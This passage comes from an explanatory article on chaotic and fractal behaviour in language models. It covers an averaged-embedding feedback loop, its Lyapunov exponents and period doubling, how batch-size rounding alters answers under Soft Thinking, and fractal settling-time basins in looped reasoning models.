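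The study also describes fractal structure in the sequence of hidden states a model passes through while writing a single answer. It treats the dimension of this structure as a rough indicator, not a precise value. Like the fractal patterns in text, this structure belongs to one sequence and doesn't separate one answer from another. The study compared the paths of the runs but did not examine whether the runs reached different conclusions.

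### Feeding a model its own average output

Jones studied a loop in which the model never chooses a token, so small differences have a better chance of surviving. The model calculates the probability $p_t(x)$ of every token $t$, averages the tokens' embeddings $e_t$ with those probabilities as weights, and takes the average as its next input:

$$F(x) = \sum_t p_t(x)\, e_t$$

The prompt stays fixed, and each new average replaces the previous one, so the model always processes the same prompt followed by a single vector. This vector has 896 numbers in the smallest model.

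The derivative of $F$ shows how much one step magnifies a small difference. For models that use the same embeddings for input and output, it is

$$\frac{1}{\tau}\,\Sigma_p\, J$$

where $J$ is the effect of the input on the model's final vector, $\tau$ is the temperature and $\Sigma_p$ is the covariance of the embeddings under the current probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are.

Suppose only two tokens matter, with embeddings one unit apart and scores that differ by 1. Then $\Sigma_p/\tau$ is 0.0005 at a temperature of 0.1, because one token gets nearly all the probability. It is 0.20 at a temperature of 1 and falls to 0.02 at 10, where the probabilities hardly depend on the scores. Chaos is therefore most likely at moderate temperatures, when several tokens have substantial probability. In four long series of tests, Jones found it between temperatures of about 0.63 and 1.9.

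Jones also changed the loop by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the model's internal state. At some settings, the loop ends up repeating a phrase forever, such as "is it is it", while at others it never repeats. As the steering strength changes between these settings, a loop that repeats every 3 steps starts to repeat every 6, then every 12, and so on, which is a classic route to chaos. In many simple chaotic systems, the change needed for each further doubling shrinks by a factor that approaches 4.6692. The last factor Jones measured was 4.6688.

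Positive Lyapunov exponents appeared in models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, 20.8% of the tested combinations of steering and temperature were chaotic, with exponents of up to 0.64. At the highest rate, a difference of $10^{-10}$ grows to full size in 36 steps. Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters had only six confirmed chaotic combinations out of 1,024. But larger models weren't always less chaotic. Without steering, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 was chaotic at more temperatures than the 7-billion-parameter one for all eight test prompts.

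Most of these results are measurements over a limited number of steps, and some loops that look chaotic eventually settle. Of 192 loops that looked chaotic, sampled from each of two main maps of the smallest model, 176 from one map and 143 from the other had still not settled after 100,000 steps. The rest had started to repeat after between 600 and 97,500 steps. Jones proved that certain repeating loops exist, using arithmetic that strictly bounds every rounding error.

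### When rounding changes the text

Language model servers usually process several requests together in a batch. Batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding. Jones ran 192 chaotic and 192 periodic loops of the smallest model twice in 64-bit arithmetic, changing only the batch. The text changed in 173 of the chaotic loops and 7 of the periodic ones. When he kept the calculation sizes fixed, every run was identical to the last bit, so hidden randomness was not the cause.

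A periodic loop shrinks a small rounding difference, while a chaotic one magnifies it. This distinction mostly disappears with the 16-bit numbers common in practice, where nearly all the loops separated within one or two steps, including the periodic ones.

Jones also tested whether such differences change a model's final answers. Soft Thinking is a published method that feeds back an average of the most probable tokens while the model reasons. When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model used this method, reducing the batch size from 16 to 8 changed its answers to 21% of 256 school maths problems. With ordinary greedy reasoning, the same reduction changed only 2.3% of its answers.

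The averaging may not be the cause, though. Feeding back only the single most probable token within the same procedure changed 17.6%, which is not clearly different from 21%. The model also solved far fewer problems with this procedure, at most 30% compared with 89% by ordinary reasoning.

In three models trained for reasoning, nearly all the changed answers came from problems on which the model ran into a length limit. When the model finished in time under both batch sizes, changing the batch size changed 3 of 480 answers with Soft Thinking and none of 477 with ordinary sampling. Rounding could alter the path of the reasoning, but it rarely changed the final answer when the model had time to finish.

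### How this loop differs from ordinary sampling

Ordinary generation chooses one token at each step and discards the alternatives. It also keeps everything written so far, so the input grows and the model never returns to the same state. Jones's loop does neither. At very low temperatures it approaches greedy decoding, but still with only one token after the prompt, and he describes normal sampling as a different system. A Lyapunov exponent calculated for the loop therefore doesn't apply to a chatbot.

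With sampling, the natural boundary is the set of prompts for which two final answers are equally probable. If answers can't exceed a fixed length, these probabilities are sums and products of finitely many next-token probabilities. In exact arithmetic, the boundary is then made of smooth pieces, for the same reason as in a single prediction. Longer answers allow more pieces, but only an unlimited length could make the boundary fractal.

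### What researchers have proved and measured

Farid's survey, from November 2026, covers about 200 papers and lists fifteen concepts from the study of dynamical systems. For each concept, Farid notes whether researchers have proved it in a mathematical model, measured it in trained networks or only conjectured it. These four bear on fractal boundaries:

| Concept | In training | In generation |
|---|---|---|
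| Growth of small differences | Measured | Measured |
| Period doubling and chaos | Proved in simple models, partly measured in a transformer | Period doubling measured in the averaged loop |
| Basins with different destinations | Measured | Conjectured |
| Fractal boundary | Measured | No study found |

The first entry for generation rests on *Chaos in reason* and Jones's loop. Farid also says that nobody has measured the Lyapunov exponent of ordinary generation. This is compatible with the entry, because researchers have seen nearby texts separate and have measured exponents for the averaged loop, but have no reliable exponent for ordinary text.

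The conjecture about basins concerns whether a prompt leads the model to repeat itself forever. In Farid's own tests with greedy decoding, GPT-2 fell into such a loop on 37 of 40 prompts. With random sampling, the loops were not permanent, because the repeated tokens became more probable with each repetition only up to a point, which always left some chance of escape. At a temperature of 0.3, 68% of the texts ended in a loop, and at 0.9 or above none did. A prompt near the edge of a basin could therefore lead to a loop on one attempt and not on the next, which makes it harder to say where the basin ends.

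### Chaos without a fractal border

The chaos in Jones's loop doesn't prove that the border between answers is fractal, because neither property implies the other. Newton's method, for example, has a fractal border, yet every starting point off the border settles down to a solution.

Conversely, a chaotic program can have a simple decision boundary. For example, a program could carry two numbers, applying the tent map from the previous section to the first at every step and leaving the second alone. The tent map doubles small differences, so the program is chaotic, with a Lyapunov exponent of $\log 2$, or about 0.69. At the end, the program answers "yes" if the second number is positive, so the border between "yes" and "no" is a straight line.

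A reasoning model could behave similarly. Two runs on the same sum might use different words and do the steps in a different order, yet both arrive at 12. Their text would diverge quickly, but the answer would depend only on the numbers in the question. Answers rarely changed on problems that the models finished, which suggests that this is common.

Chaos in a loop's probabilities may not show in its text. Jones found a loop whose most probable tokens repeated every seven steps, without exception over 2,000 steps, while the probabilities behind them varied chaotically.

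His maps of chaotic and periodic loops do have intricate borders. But the axes are temperature and steering strength, so the borders separate settings, like the borders in training, and don't show which prompts lead to which answers.

### The nearest measurement

*Fractal basins trap latent reasoning* (Lai, Bao and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest thing to a fractal border between answers. The paper studies looped reasoning models, which pass a hidden state through the same layers repeatedly until the answer stops changing, without writing out any steps. The tasks included Sudoku, mazes, visual puzzles and arithmetic. One model was a language model with 140 million parameters, adapted for the arithmetic task.

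These models usually start from an arbitrary hidden state. The team kept the puzzle fixed, varied the starting state over a two-dimensional slice, and counted how many loops the model needed from each point. On easy puzzles, the count changed little across the slice. On hard ones, maps of the count looked fractal, and the model could need very different numbers of loops from two almost identical starting states.

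The delays came from answers that were nearly right, such as a Sudoku grid with a repeated digit or a maze path that leads to a dead end. The hidden state moves towards such an answer from some directions, slows down near it, and eventually leaves in another direction. Two neighbouring starting states can approach it on slightly different sides and then take different routes, even though both reach the correct answer.

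When Lai and colleagues zoomed in, some models appeared to produce true fractals. Others produced "slim" fractals, whose dimension falls as the magnification increases, until the border looks like an ordinary curve. Their statistics across hundreds of puzzles use an exponent $\alpha$ calculated from points one to five pixels apart. Those distances span only a factor of five, so the evidence for fractals comes mainly from the zooms on individual puzzles.

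These are borders between fast and slow runs. The statistics include only slices where at least 90% of the starting states reached the model's final solution, so nearly every point in them led to the same answer. The axes describe the starting state rather than the puzzle, and a user normally can't control that state.

One of their experiments did include borders between answers. They trained a small looped transformer to solve eight equations with eight unknowns, each equal to 0, 1 or 2, which gives 6,561 possible answers. Early in training, different starting states led to different answers, most of them wrong. The hidden state moved smoothly to a nearby answer, and the map of settling times was not fractal.

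After about 150,000 training steps, the model stopped settling on wrong answers and only slowed down near them. The fractal pattern appeared in the settling times as starting states began to lead to the correct answer instead of to different answers. The team did not report a dimension for the earlier borders between answers, so these may have been more complicated than the settling times suggest.

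Jones's loop would suit a direct measurement because he proved that, at one setting, it can end in either of two cycles. From some starting vectors it repeats "is it" forever, and from others it repeats a blank line followed by "The existence". The proof covers only starting vectors within about $10^{-200}$ of each cycle, and the border between the two basins lies outside those regions. Researchers could colour a plane of starting vectors by the cycle each one reaches and measure $\alpha$ over several factors of ten in scale. For ordinary generation, they would have to vary the prompt instead, let the model finish each answer, and colour the plane by the final answer, ignoring differences in wording and length.
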